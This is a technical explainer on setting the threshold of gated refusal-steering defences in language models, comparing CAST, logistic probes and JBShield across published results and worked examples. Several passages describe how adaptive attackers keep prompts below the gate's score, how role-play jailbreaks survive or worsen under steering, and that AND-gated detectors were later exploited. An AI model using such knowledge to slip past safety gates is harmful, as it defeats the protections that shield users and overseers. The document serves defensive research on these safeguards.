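# Setting the detection threshold of conditional refusal steering when attackers adapt

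## Refusal steering, its gate and the two errors a gate can make

Conditional refusal steering is a method for making a language model refuse harmful requests without retraining it. While the model reads a prompt, a detector, called the gate, computes a trigger score from the model's internal activity. If the score passes a threshold, θ, the software adds a fixed vector to that activity, which pushes the model toward refusing. Otherwise the model runs as usual. The choice of θ determines which harmful prompts the gate misses and which harmless ones the model refuses.

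### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state or activations, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the result to predict the next token. Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

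Harmful and harmless prompts tend to land in different parts of that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states in each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is an arrow that points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. They computed such an arrow at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction, then chose as the refusal direction the one that best switched refusal on and off in a validation set.

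The method worked on 13 open chat models. When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction from the hidden states, the models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Adding the direction is a single line of arithmetic:

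h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the refusal direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The model's weights don't change. If α is too small, the push may do nothing, and if it is too large, it can wreck the text. Suitable values of α also differ between models. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used a strength of 1.7 on Hermes 2 Pro and 26 on a smaller model, Danube 3.

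Speaking of "the" refusal direction is a simplification. Lee and colleagues extracted theirs differently, from 10,000 pairs in which the same instruction came with the opening words of either a refusal or a willing answer. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared vectors from three extraction methods. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 would mean the same direction, yet they acted through largely the same connections inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also disputes that a single direction fully accounts for refusal. This isn't a problem for a gate, because it needs only a vector that reliably produces refusals when added, and several vectors do.

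### Why steering needs a gate

The steering formula doesn't take the user's request into account, so it pushes the model toward refusal whether the prompt is about explosives or stretching, as the yoga answer shows. Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured this effect in seven models. They tested each model without steering, with steering on every prompt, and with a gate that turned steering on only when the model's internal activations suggested the prompt was harmful. The test prompts were 450 harmful requests from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset.

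| Model | Harmful refused: unsteered | always steered | gated | Harmless refused: unsteered | always steered | gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
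| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |

On Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 98.0% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 91.8% on harmless ones, so the model refused nearly everything. With the gate, it refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. On six of the seven models, the gate lowers refusal of harmful prompts by 7 to 16 points compared with constant steering, and brings refusal of harmless prompts to within a few points of the unsteered rate.

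These numbers call for some caution because the harmless prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, were easy to tell from harmful ones. Lee and colleagues also counted refusals generously. They recorded one whenever a classifier labelled the response a refusal or the response contained a word from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". A response that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore have counted as a refusal.

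The gate performs less well on harder prompts. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested the same gated method on four newer models. Its harmful prompts were requests that each model had answered, together with close variants, and its harmless prompts used the wording or structure of the harmful ones. Gemma 3 4B refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts without steering, 71.6% with constant steering and 23.2% with gated steering. The gate therefore still prevented many wrong refusals, but it also lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 87.1% to 58.5%, a larger drop than on the easier prompts.

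Some refusal vectors may not need a gate at every strength. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) derives a direction from the difference between an undefended model and a copy trained against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Adding this direction on every prompt made Qwen3-8B refuse jailbreaks, while false refusals stayed near zero at moderate strength and reached about 21% at the strongest setting. This vector caused far fewer false refusals than the ones in the table, but finding it required a round of training.

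### Four outcomes and two error rates

A gate makes a yes-or-no decision about a prompt that is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a developer runs a gate on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and gets the following results.

| | Gate fires | Gate stays off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 170 (detections) | 30 (misses) | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 (false alarms) | 950 (correct passes) | 1,000 |

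The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the gate does not fire, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. The detection rate is the remaining 85%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts on which the gate fires, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Each rate is computed from its own row, so doubling the number of harmless prompts in the test would not change the miss rate.

Both rates depend on θ. Suppose a higher trigger score means a more harmful-looking prompt (the same argument applies in reverse to gates that score the other way). If the developer lowers θ, every prompt that triggered the gate before still does, and some new ones do too. Misses fall if the new prompts include harmful ones, but false alarms rise if they include harmless ones. Lowering θ can reduce misses without adding false alarms only if the two groups' scores don't overlap in that range. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which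 describes a gated method of this kind, reports this trade-off on two models, where lower thresholds caught most of the prompts that called for steering but switched steering on for too many others.

Each threshold produces a pair of error rates, called its operating point. The table above gives one operating point. A stricter threshold on the same gate might detect 60% of harmful prompts with 0.5% false alarms, and a looser one might detect 97% with 20% false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible θ. A good gate's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are rare.

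People often summarize the curve with a single number, the area under it (AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is how Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) define AUROC in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. A perfect gate gets 1.0 and a coin flip gets 0.5. In a rough guide for medical tests from the tutorial *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, 0.9 or higher counts as excellent.

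AUROC can mislead as a measure of a gate because it averages over all thresholds, while a working gate uses only one. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two ways of building a detector when the developer has only a few labelled prompts from the model in question. The better detector's AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, which a working gate might use, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts while the other caught 62.8%.

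### Gate errors and system errors

The gate's decision is only one factor in whether a user sees a refusal or an answer, so a refusal rate is not a detection rate, though the two are easy to confuse. A system error is a harmful prompt that gets a harmful answer, or a harmless prompt that gets a refusal. Gate errors and system errors can each occur without the other.

When the gate misses a harmful prompt, the model still has whatever safety training it came with. In the test by Lee and colleagues, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 80.7% of the harmful prompts without steering, so most misses on that model would have done no damage. Some misses even seem to have helped, since the model refused 390 of the 450 harmful prompts with gated steering and only 380 with constant steering. Assuming that the model answers the same input in the same way each time, the gate missed at least ten prompts that the model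 refused on its own but would not have refused under steering.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the miss rate for Hermes 2 Pro. Constant steering produced 441 refusals of harmful prompts, and gated steering produced 375. When the gate fires, the model receives the same steering as it would under constant steering, so the 66 lost refusals can only come from prompts on which the gate stayed off. The gate therefore missed at least 66 of the 450 harmful prompts, or about 15%. The true rate may well be higher, because the model refuses some of the prompts the gate misses without any steering.

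Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect refusal vector can fail to produce a refusal even when the gate correctly detects a harmful prompt and the software adds the vector. Danube 3, for example, refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts when steering was on for all of them, so a gate with no misses would have produced the same refusal rate.

The clearest case comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who tested Falcon-Mamba-7B against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that a judge scored as having obtained harmful output, was 81.5% without a defence and 30.0% with steering, whether gated or always on. Removing the gate eliminated every possible miss but did not stop a larger share of the attacks, so the remaining failures come from the steering. In many responses, the model opened with a disclaimer, then drifted back into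 the character and complied. On another model, Mistral-7B, steering raised the success rate of these attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. No choice of θ fixes that problem, and a lower θ could make it worse.

The false alarm rate likewise differs from the rate of over-refusal. Over-refusal includes every harmless prompt that the whole system refuses, even those the model would have refused without steering. Bosco and Srinivasan measured it on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones. On this set, the unsteered model refused 32.5% of prompts and the gate fired on 21%. If the two groups had not overlapped and steering had always caused a refusal, the steered system would have refused 53.5%, but it refused 46.3%. A version that returned a stock refusal for every flagged prompt refused 47.5%, which implies that about six points of the false alarms fell on prompts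 the model would have refused anyway. The remaining point or so reflects flagged prompts that the model answered despite the steering.

Anyone tuning a threshold needs the gate's own error rates as well as the system's. An over-refusal rate of 46.3% does not mean that the gate has a false-alarm rate of 46.3%, or that raising θ could bring over-refusal below 32.5%.

### Prompts that stay fixed and attackers who do not

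Lee and colleagues ran a static evaluation of their gate, meaning that the test prompts either existed before the defence or were written without regard to it. Most of the figures above come from static evaluations. These evaluations can still include effective attacks, such as the role-playing jailbreaks, but the wording of the attacks does not change in response to the gate.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses prompts in response to the defence. Bosco and Srinivasan assume an attacker who controls the prompt and may tune it against the detector, but cannot alter the detector or the model's weights. They therefore distinguish whether a gate can handle kinds of attack that were absent from its training data from whether it can handle someone who is working against it. Other attackers may know less, have less freedom to reword the request, or get only a few tries.

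A miss rate of 15% at a given threshold θ describes how a gate performs on a particular collection of harmful prompts. An attacker who adapts looks for harmful prompts outside that collection that score below θ. Harmless prompts come from ordinary users, who have no reason to change what they write, so the false alarms that a developer accepts by lowering θ are likely to be real and lasting. It is much less clear whether the lower threshold stops the attacker or only gives them a slightly lower score to aim for.

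## How the gate scores a prompt and where its default threshold comes from

An attacker evades the gate by keeping the prompt's score below the threshold θ. Lee and colleagues call their version of the method conditional activation steering (CAST). In addition to the refusal direction v, CAST has a condition vector c at each layer, which it uses only to score the prompt.

### Building the condition vector

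To find c, Lee and colleagues built a contrast set of harmful and harmless prompts. They started from Sorry-Bench, which sorts harmful requests into 45 categories, and used the language model Mixtral 8x7B to write variations until they had 90 prompts per category, or 4,050 in all. They paired each one with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca. One pair matches a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner with a request for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing.

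The prompts in that pair differ in topic, tone and length as well as in harmfulness, so the vector may track those differences too. Lee and colleagues used more closely matched pairs in a second experiment on specific subjects such as crime and legal advice. They had a language model rewrite each Alpaca instruction to fit the subject while keeping its first word and approximate length, so that "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist".

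Lee and colleagues represent each prompt as a single point at each layer by averaging the hidden states of all its tokens. They note that averaging may introduce biases related to prompt length, and that using only the last token may work better when the training prompts are long.

Finally, they subtract the overall mean from every point and run principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most. This first principal component becomes c. The analysis doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so c will capture harmfulness if that is the largest difference among the prompts, but if they differ more in length or format, c may capture that instead. The difference of averages that Arditi and colleagues used doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the two labelled groups directly.

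### From a hidden state to a yes or no

When a new prompt arrives, the gate projects its hidden state h onto c, which means finding the part of h that lies along c. It then computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection:

score = cos(h, proj_c h), where proj_c h = (c·h / c·c) c

Since cosine similarity ignores length and the projection always lies on the line through c, the formula simplifies to

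score = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and a hidden state that points along c gets the same score as one that points the opposite way. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, which limits each component to between −1 and 1. The simplified formula is then only an approximation, though tanh barely changes small components.

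A step function turns the score into a decision. It equals 1 if the score is above θ and 0 otherwise, and the software multiplies the refusal vector by the result:

h′ = h + f(score) · αv

At some layers, the gate has to fire when the score is below θ instead of above it. Judging by the formula, this is probably because Lee and colleagues subtract the mean when they extract c, but the gate scores the raw hidden state, which still contains whatever all prompts have in common. Harmfulness can add to that shared part or cancel some of it, and which it does may differ from layer to layer. Reversing the comparison makes the gate fire on exactly the prompts it would otherwise have passed, and Lee and colleagues also use this to build models that refuse everything outside one subject, such as health.

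CAST checks the condition only once, when the model first processes the prompt. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check happens at layer 7 and the steering at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, so the result is available before the hidden state reaches the steered layers. If the gate fires, the software adds the refusal vector for every token of the response. A single check takes little compute, but the gate can't react if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer, and a false alarm affects the whole response.

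Bosco and Srinivasan also decide once per prompt whether to steer, but for a different reason. The tokens that follow a flagged prompt tend to score as harmful too, so a gate that checked each token would keep firing and push every response toward refusal. *GAPS* (2026) instead uses a gate that decides at every generation step which individual numbers in the hidden state to steer.

A small change in the threshold θ can make the gate misclassify prompts. In an online demonstration for *CAST*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues set up Hermes 2 Pro to refuse legal questions, with a gate that fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.038. Four legal prompts scored between 0.0296 and 0.0352, and four unrelated ones, such as a request for a short story about a dog, scored between 0.0394 and 0.0416, so the gate classified all eight correctly. A θ of 0.040 would have flagged three of the unrelated prompts,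 and a θ of 0.035 would have missed a question about AI and medical malpractice.

The scores are small because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Ignoring the sign, the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. A cosine of 0.038 corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees.

### How the search picks a threshold

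Lee and colleagues choose θ with a grid search. They run each prompt in the contrast set through the model once and record the prompt's score at every layer. They then try the combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction, and keep the one with the highest F1.

F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

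F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gate in the earlier example had 170 detections, 30 misses and 50 false alarms. Its precision is 170 out of 220, or 77%, its recall is 85%, and its F1 is 0.81, where 1 is a perfect score.

A low F1 is harder to interpret, because even a gate that fires on every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67 on the contrast set. The set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so that gate would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The legal gate in the demonstration had an F1 of 0.829, which is only about halfway between 0.67 and a perfect score if its prompts were balanced in the same way. F1 also changes with the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which makes it a poor target for a gate whose users send mostly harmless ones.

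The search measures F1 on the same prompts that produced c. The final test used different prompts from the same two datasets. The resulting θ is therefore the best cutoff for telling Sorry-Bench requests from Alpaca instructions, but it may not be the best for other kinds of prompts. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since Lee and colleagues found that performance levelled off quickly as they added examples.

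For the general "harmful" condition, the search produced these settings:

| Model | Layers in model | Layer checked | Gate fires when score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 32 | 7 | below 0.048 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 32 | 8 | below 0.065 |
| OLMo SFT | 32 | 8 | below 0.040 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 24 | 8 | above 0.031 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 63 | 7 | above 0.139 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 24 | 15 | above 0.050 |
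| Zephyr Beta | 32 | 2 | above 0.558 |

These thresholds don't carry over between models. Lee and colleagues report that useful thresholds lay between 0.0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr's harmful condition. A developer who copied Zephyr's rule to Hermes 2 Pro would probably get a gate that never fires. Even the two Qwen models have thresholds that differ by a factor of more than four.

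Closely related models have more similar settings. Lee and colleagues also searched for separate thresholds for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice on Hermes 2 Pro and Llama 3.1. Hermes 2 Pro is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 3.1. The comparison direction matched in all five categories, and the chosen layers were never more than two apart. The thresholds were similar for some categories, such as sexual content (0.037 and 0.034), but not for hate speech (0.029 and 0.013). Settings from a closely related model may therefore be a reasonable starting point, but each model still needs its own search.

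The search can select different layers and thresholds for the same model. For legal questions on Hermes 2 Pro, the paper lists layer 4 and a threshold of 0.021, while the demonstration uses layer 7 and 0.038. Different training prompts or a different search range could explain this. Lee and colleagues also say they limited the search to the first half of the layers in every model, but the paper lists layer 15 for Danube 3, which is in the second half.

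Lee and colleagues note that a developer can move θ to loosen or tighten the guardrail. On Hermes 2 Pro, where the gate fires below θ, raising θ makes it fire on more prompts. They illustrate the effect of moving θ with a diagram but write that "we do not explore it further in this study". Each of their published results therefore uses one threshold, chosen by F1, so the results don't show how many more harmful prompts the gate would catch if the developer accepted, say, twice as many false alarms.

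### What another team got from the same search

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) runs CAST on six models with the original code. It follows the same procedure, searching the first 15 layers, or the first half in shallower models, for the highest F1 on the training prompts. The table shows the settings and the results on 500 prompts about planning crimes and 500 harmless ones.

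| Model | Layer | θ | Crime refused: unsteered | always steered | gated | Harmless refused: always steered | gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 0.035 | 42.2% | 84.6% | 81.8% | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 0.042 | 44.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 0.040 | 25.4% | 75.2% | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.045 | 31.6% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 49.6% | 19.0% |
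| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.051 | 32.8% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 0.038 | 34.8% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 19.4% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the gate worked as intended, with few false refusals and almost no loss of correct ones. It failed in opposite ways on the two smaller Llama models. On the 1B model, gated steering gave exactly the same refusal rates as constant steering, which suggests that the gate fired on practically every prompt. On the 3B model, the gate cut refusals of crime prompts from 75.2% to 41.2%, so by the same reasoning as for Hermes 2 Pro, it must have missed at least 34% of those prompts.

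The thresholds for those two models were 0.042 and 0.040. Gates with similar values of θ can evidently behave very differently, because their behavior depends on where θ falls among the scores of a given model's prompts. The subject of the prompts also affects how a gate behaves. On hate speech, the gated 1B model refused 70.8% of harmful prompts and only 1.0% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues tested five subjects but list only one layer and threshold for each model, and they don't list the comparison direction, so it is hard to tell whether the failure on crime came from a poor condition vector, an unsuitable threshold or a reversed comparison.

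The F1 target is another possible cause. When the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily, a gate that fires on every prompt still gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, and a stricter threshold may score lower. A search for the highest F1 would then choose that gate, and the procedure would not flag this as a failure.

Kasliwal and colleagues were comparing CAST with their own method, which edits the model's weights, so they may have put less effort into tuning CAST than its inventors did. They also ran each test with only one random seed. Even so, a developer who follows the published recipe on a new model is in much the same position, so these results are a good reason to measure the gate's errors before relying on its default threshold.

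### Triggers with a more natural cutoff

CAST has to search for a threshold because its score has no built-in boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Other gates use scores with an obvious midpoint. *ALTSTEER* averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's hidden states and the refusal direction, keeps the sign, and fires when the result is above zero. This cutoff needs no tuning, since a positive score means that the hidden states align with the refusal direction on average. CAST could not use zero this way because its score loses the sign.

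A more common choice is a logistic probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. Bosco and Srinivasan use one as their trigger. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The gate fires if the probability p is above the threshold θ. Training adjusts w and b so that harmful prompts get high probabilities and harmless ones get low probabilities. This means the probe uses the labels, which CAST's principal component analysis does not. The probe's direction w need not be the direction that steers the model. Bosco and Srinivasan found that w detected harm well but didn't control refusal when they added it to the hidden state, so they steer with the difference of averages instead.

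The labels help only if the training prompts cover the right cases. Jailbreaks often wrap a harmful request in a standard template, and a probe can learn to recognize the template rather than the request. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe at first flagged 78% of harmless requests inside such templates. After they added such examples to the training data, the rate fell to zero.

The conventional cutoff for a logistic probe is 0.5, which is the same as s = 0. At this cutoff, the gate fires whenever a prompt is more likely to be harmful than not, assuming harmful prompts are as common in real use as they were in the training data. If half the training prompts were harmful but only one in 100 is harmful in real use, a prompt that an otherwise accurate probe scores at 0.5 has about a 1% chance of being harmful.

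The gate in *GAPS* also assumes in advance that harmful and harmless prompts are equally likely. The paper suggests a more conservative setting where most traffic is harmless, and possibly a less conservative one where attacks are common, but leaves the choice to future work. A cutoff of 0.5 is easier to copy between models than CAST's 0.048, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

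### Combining two thresholds

Some gates compare more than one score with a threshold. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) observe in *JBShield* that a model often still represents the harm in a jailbreak, but the jailbreak adds something else that pushes the model to comply. They therefore compute two scores. The toxic score measures how far the prompt differs from harmless prompts in the direction typical of harmful ones. The jailbreak score measures how far it differs from plain harmful prompts in the direction typical of jailbreaks.

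Zhang and colleagues' JBShield computes both scores from the hidden state of the last token. For the toxic score, it subtracts the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of the new prompt, then takes the cosine similarity between the result and a stored toxic direction. The jailbreak score works the same way but subtracts the average for harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model's own training to handle it. When JBShield does flag a prompt, it adds the toxic direction to the hidden state and subtracts the jailbreak direction.

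Zhang and colleagues set each threshold where Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is highest. The gate with 85% detections and 5% false alarms has a J of 0.80. Unlike F1, J doesn't depend on how many harmful and harmless prompts the set contains. With 30 calibration prompts of each type, the detector reached an average F1 of 0.94 against nine kinds of jailbreak on five models.

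Adding more calibration prompts sometimes lowered accuracy. On Mistral-7B, accuracy against PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a second language model rewrites the request, rose from 0.55 with 10 prompts of each type to 0.84 with 30, then fell to 0.79 with 50. Accuracy against jailbreaks that people had shared online fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.81 with 50.

CAST can also combine conditions, but it joins them with OR instead of AND. A developer can define separate conditions for adult content and social stereotypes, for example, each with its own vector and threshold, and steer if either one fires. The two rules have opposite effects on errors. Suppose that each of two conditions misses 10% of harmful prompts and fires on 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

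| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One condition alone | 10% | 5% |
| Fire if either condition is met (OR) | 1% | 9.75% |
| Fire only if both are met (AND) | 19% | 0.25% |

If two conditions each miss 10% of harmful prompts independently, a gate that combines them with OR misses only 10% × 10% = 1%, because both conditions have to miss the same prompt. It also raises more false alarms, since either condition can wrongly flag a harmless prompt. Combining them with AND reduces false alarms but lets more harmful prompts through, because the gate misses a prompt whenever either condition does.

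Real errors are rarely independent. If the two conditions always made the same mistakes, combining them would change nothing, so the true figures usually lie somewhere between the first row and the other two. OR also helps less when each condition covers a different subject. A condition for hate speech will rarely catch a crime prompt that the crime condition missed, so the miss rate on crime stays close to 10%. But the false alarms still add up. Five independent conditions that each fire on 2% of harmless prompts would together fire on 9.6%.

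A developer who combines conditions has to set their thresholds together. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with two independent conditions joined by OR, each condition can have a false-alarm rate of only about 2.5%. To keep the overall miss rate at 10% when they are joined by AND, each can miss only about 5%. An attacker has to get every score under its threshold to pass an OR gate, but only one to pass an AND gate. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) later exploited this weakness in AND gates.

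## Choosing a threshold from fixed data

A developer who has labelled prompts and their trigger scores can choose θ by maximising F1, by minimising the expected loss from errors, or by limiting false alarms and catching as many harmful prompts as possible within that limit. These rules can produce very different gates from the same scores.

An invented example shows how different. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of harmful prompts follow N(3,1). For any threshold,

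false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(θ)

miss rate = Φ(θ − 3)

where Φ(x) is the share of an N(0,1) distribution that lies below x. The AUROC is 0.983, so the gate ranks prompts very well. The only open question is where to put θ.

### Maximising F1

Lee and colleagues chose CAST's thresholds by F1 on a balanced set. In the invented example, F1 on a balanced set peaks at 0.93 when θ = 1.46. At that threshold, the gate misses 6.1% of harmful prompts and fires on 7.3% of harmless ones.

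Now suppose the developer computes F1 on a set in which one prompt in a thousand is harmful. The threshold that maximizes F1 rises to 3.35, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%, and the gate misses 64% of harmful prompts. The two groups have the same scores as before, and only their proportions have changed.

The formula for F1 in counts shows why:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Extra harmless prompts add false alarms but no detections, so a stricter θ pays off. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the exact condition. F1 is highest when the gate fires on every score s for which

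π p₁(s) / ((1 − π) p₀(s)) ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here π is the share of prompts that are harmful, and p₁(s) and p₀(s) are the probability densities of the score s among harmful and harmless prompts. The right-hand side depends on the gate's results over the whole test set, so whether a given prompt should trigger the gate depends on which other prompts are in the set.

If the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of prompts scored 0.3 are harmful, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the gate can reach. A worse detector should therefore fire at a lower probability. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a detector gives every prompt the same probability, flagging everything maximises expected F1, however rare harmful prompts are. This may be why CAST's gate seemed to fire on almost every prompt with Llama 3.2 1B.

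### Minimising expected cost

F1 leaves out how bad each error is. The cost rule starts from there. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt with score s is harmful is

P(harmful | s) = π p₁(s) / (π p₁(s) + (1 − π) p₀(s))

If the gate fires, the expected cost is C_FP times the probability that the prompt is harmless. If it stays off, the expected cost is C_FN times the probability that the prompt is harmful. The gate should fire when staying off would cost more. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves

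π p₁(s) C_FN > (1 − π) p₀(s) C_FP

Dividing both sides gives the rule:

p₁(s) / p₀(s) > (1 − π) C_FP / (π C_FN)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the score is of harmful prompts than of harmless ones. In the invented example it equals e^(3s − 4.5). If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the right-hand side is 0.999 / (0.001 × 100), or 9.99. Solving for s gives

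θ = (4.5 + ln 9.99) / 3 = 2.27

At this threshold the gate misses 23% of harmful prompts and fires on 1.2% of harmless ones.

Equivalently, the gate should fire when the probability that the prompt is harmful exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), which is 1/101 here. It should therefore fire on some prompts that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that sensibly declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

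A large error in the assumed costs can change the error rates substantially, but a small one hardly matters. In this example, each tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers θ by 0.77. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, θ is 1.50 and both error rates are 6.7%. If it costs as much as 10, θ is 3.03 and the gate misses about half of all harmful prompts. Using a θ of 2.33 instead of 2.27, however, raises the total expected cost by less than half a percent.

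The costs also have to reflect what the gate changes. Elkan warns that people often measure the entries of a cost table from different baselines, which makes the table contradictory. For a gate, the cost of a miss is the extra harm that firing would have prevented, which is small if the model already refuses most harmful prompts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, constant steering on Hermes 2 Pro raised refusals of harmful prompts by 78.7 points and refusals of harmless ones by 90.8 points. On Qwen 1.5 32B, the increases were 3.8 and 77.6 points.

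Suppose a developer considers one harmful answer as bad as 100 wrongful refusals. An average miss is then about as bad as 87 false alarms on Hermes 2 Pro, but only about as bad as five on Qwen 1.5 32B. In the invented example, these ratios would put θ at 2.31 and about 3.3, respectively. The averages are crude, since prompts near the threshold may respond to steering differently from the rest, but the gap between the two models is too large to ignore. Where steering makes attacks more successful, as it did for role-playing jailbreaks on Mistral-7B, a detection is worse than a miss, so the best policy for those prompts is never to steer.

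Developers don't need to know p₁ and p₀ to apply the cost rule. They can measure both error rates at each candidate θ and choose the θ with the lowest value of

π × C_FN × miss rate + (1 − π) × C_FP × false-alarm rate

Because π enters the formula separately, the test set can be balanced even if real traffic is not. The same correction works for a logistic probe trained on balanced data. With the costs and prevalence above, the gate should fire when the probe's output exceeds 0.91, not 0.5. This assumes the probe's probabilities are accurate for balanced data.

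A single cutoff is best only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, as it does for two normal distributions with the same spread. This may not hold for a real gate, especially if the scores from some attacks cluster in a narrow band.

### Setting a false-alarm budget

Few developers can say how much harm a miss causes or what share of their users' prompts are harmful. They can more easily decide what share of harmless prompts they are willing to refuse. Under the Neyman–Pearson approach, the developer sets a limit α on one type of error and minimises the other. If the limit is on false alarms, the developer chooses the lowest θ that keeps the gate's false-alarm rate at or below α.

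To compute this benign-calibrated threshold, the developer scores a set of harmless prompts and takes the value that a share α of them exceeds. This calculation doesn't use harmful prompts or π. In the invented example, α = 1% gives θ = 2.33 and a miss rate of 25%.

Anthropic has used this approach for classifiers that block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) sets thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One version has two stages, each with its own rule for setting the threshold. The first classifier uses little compute and checks all traffic, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It passes about 10% of traffic to a second classifier, which uses more compute and has a threshold set to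 meet the 0.1% refusal rate. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

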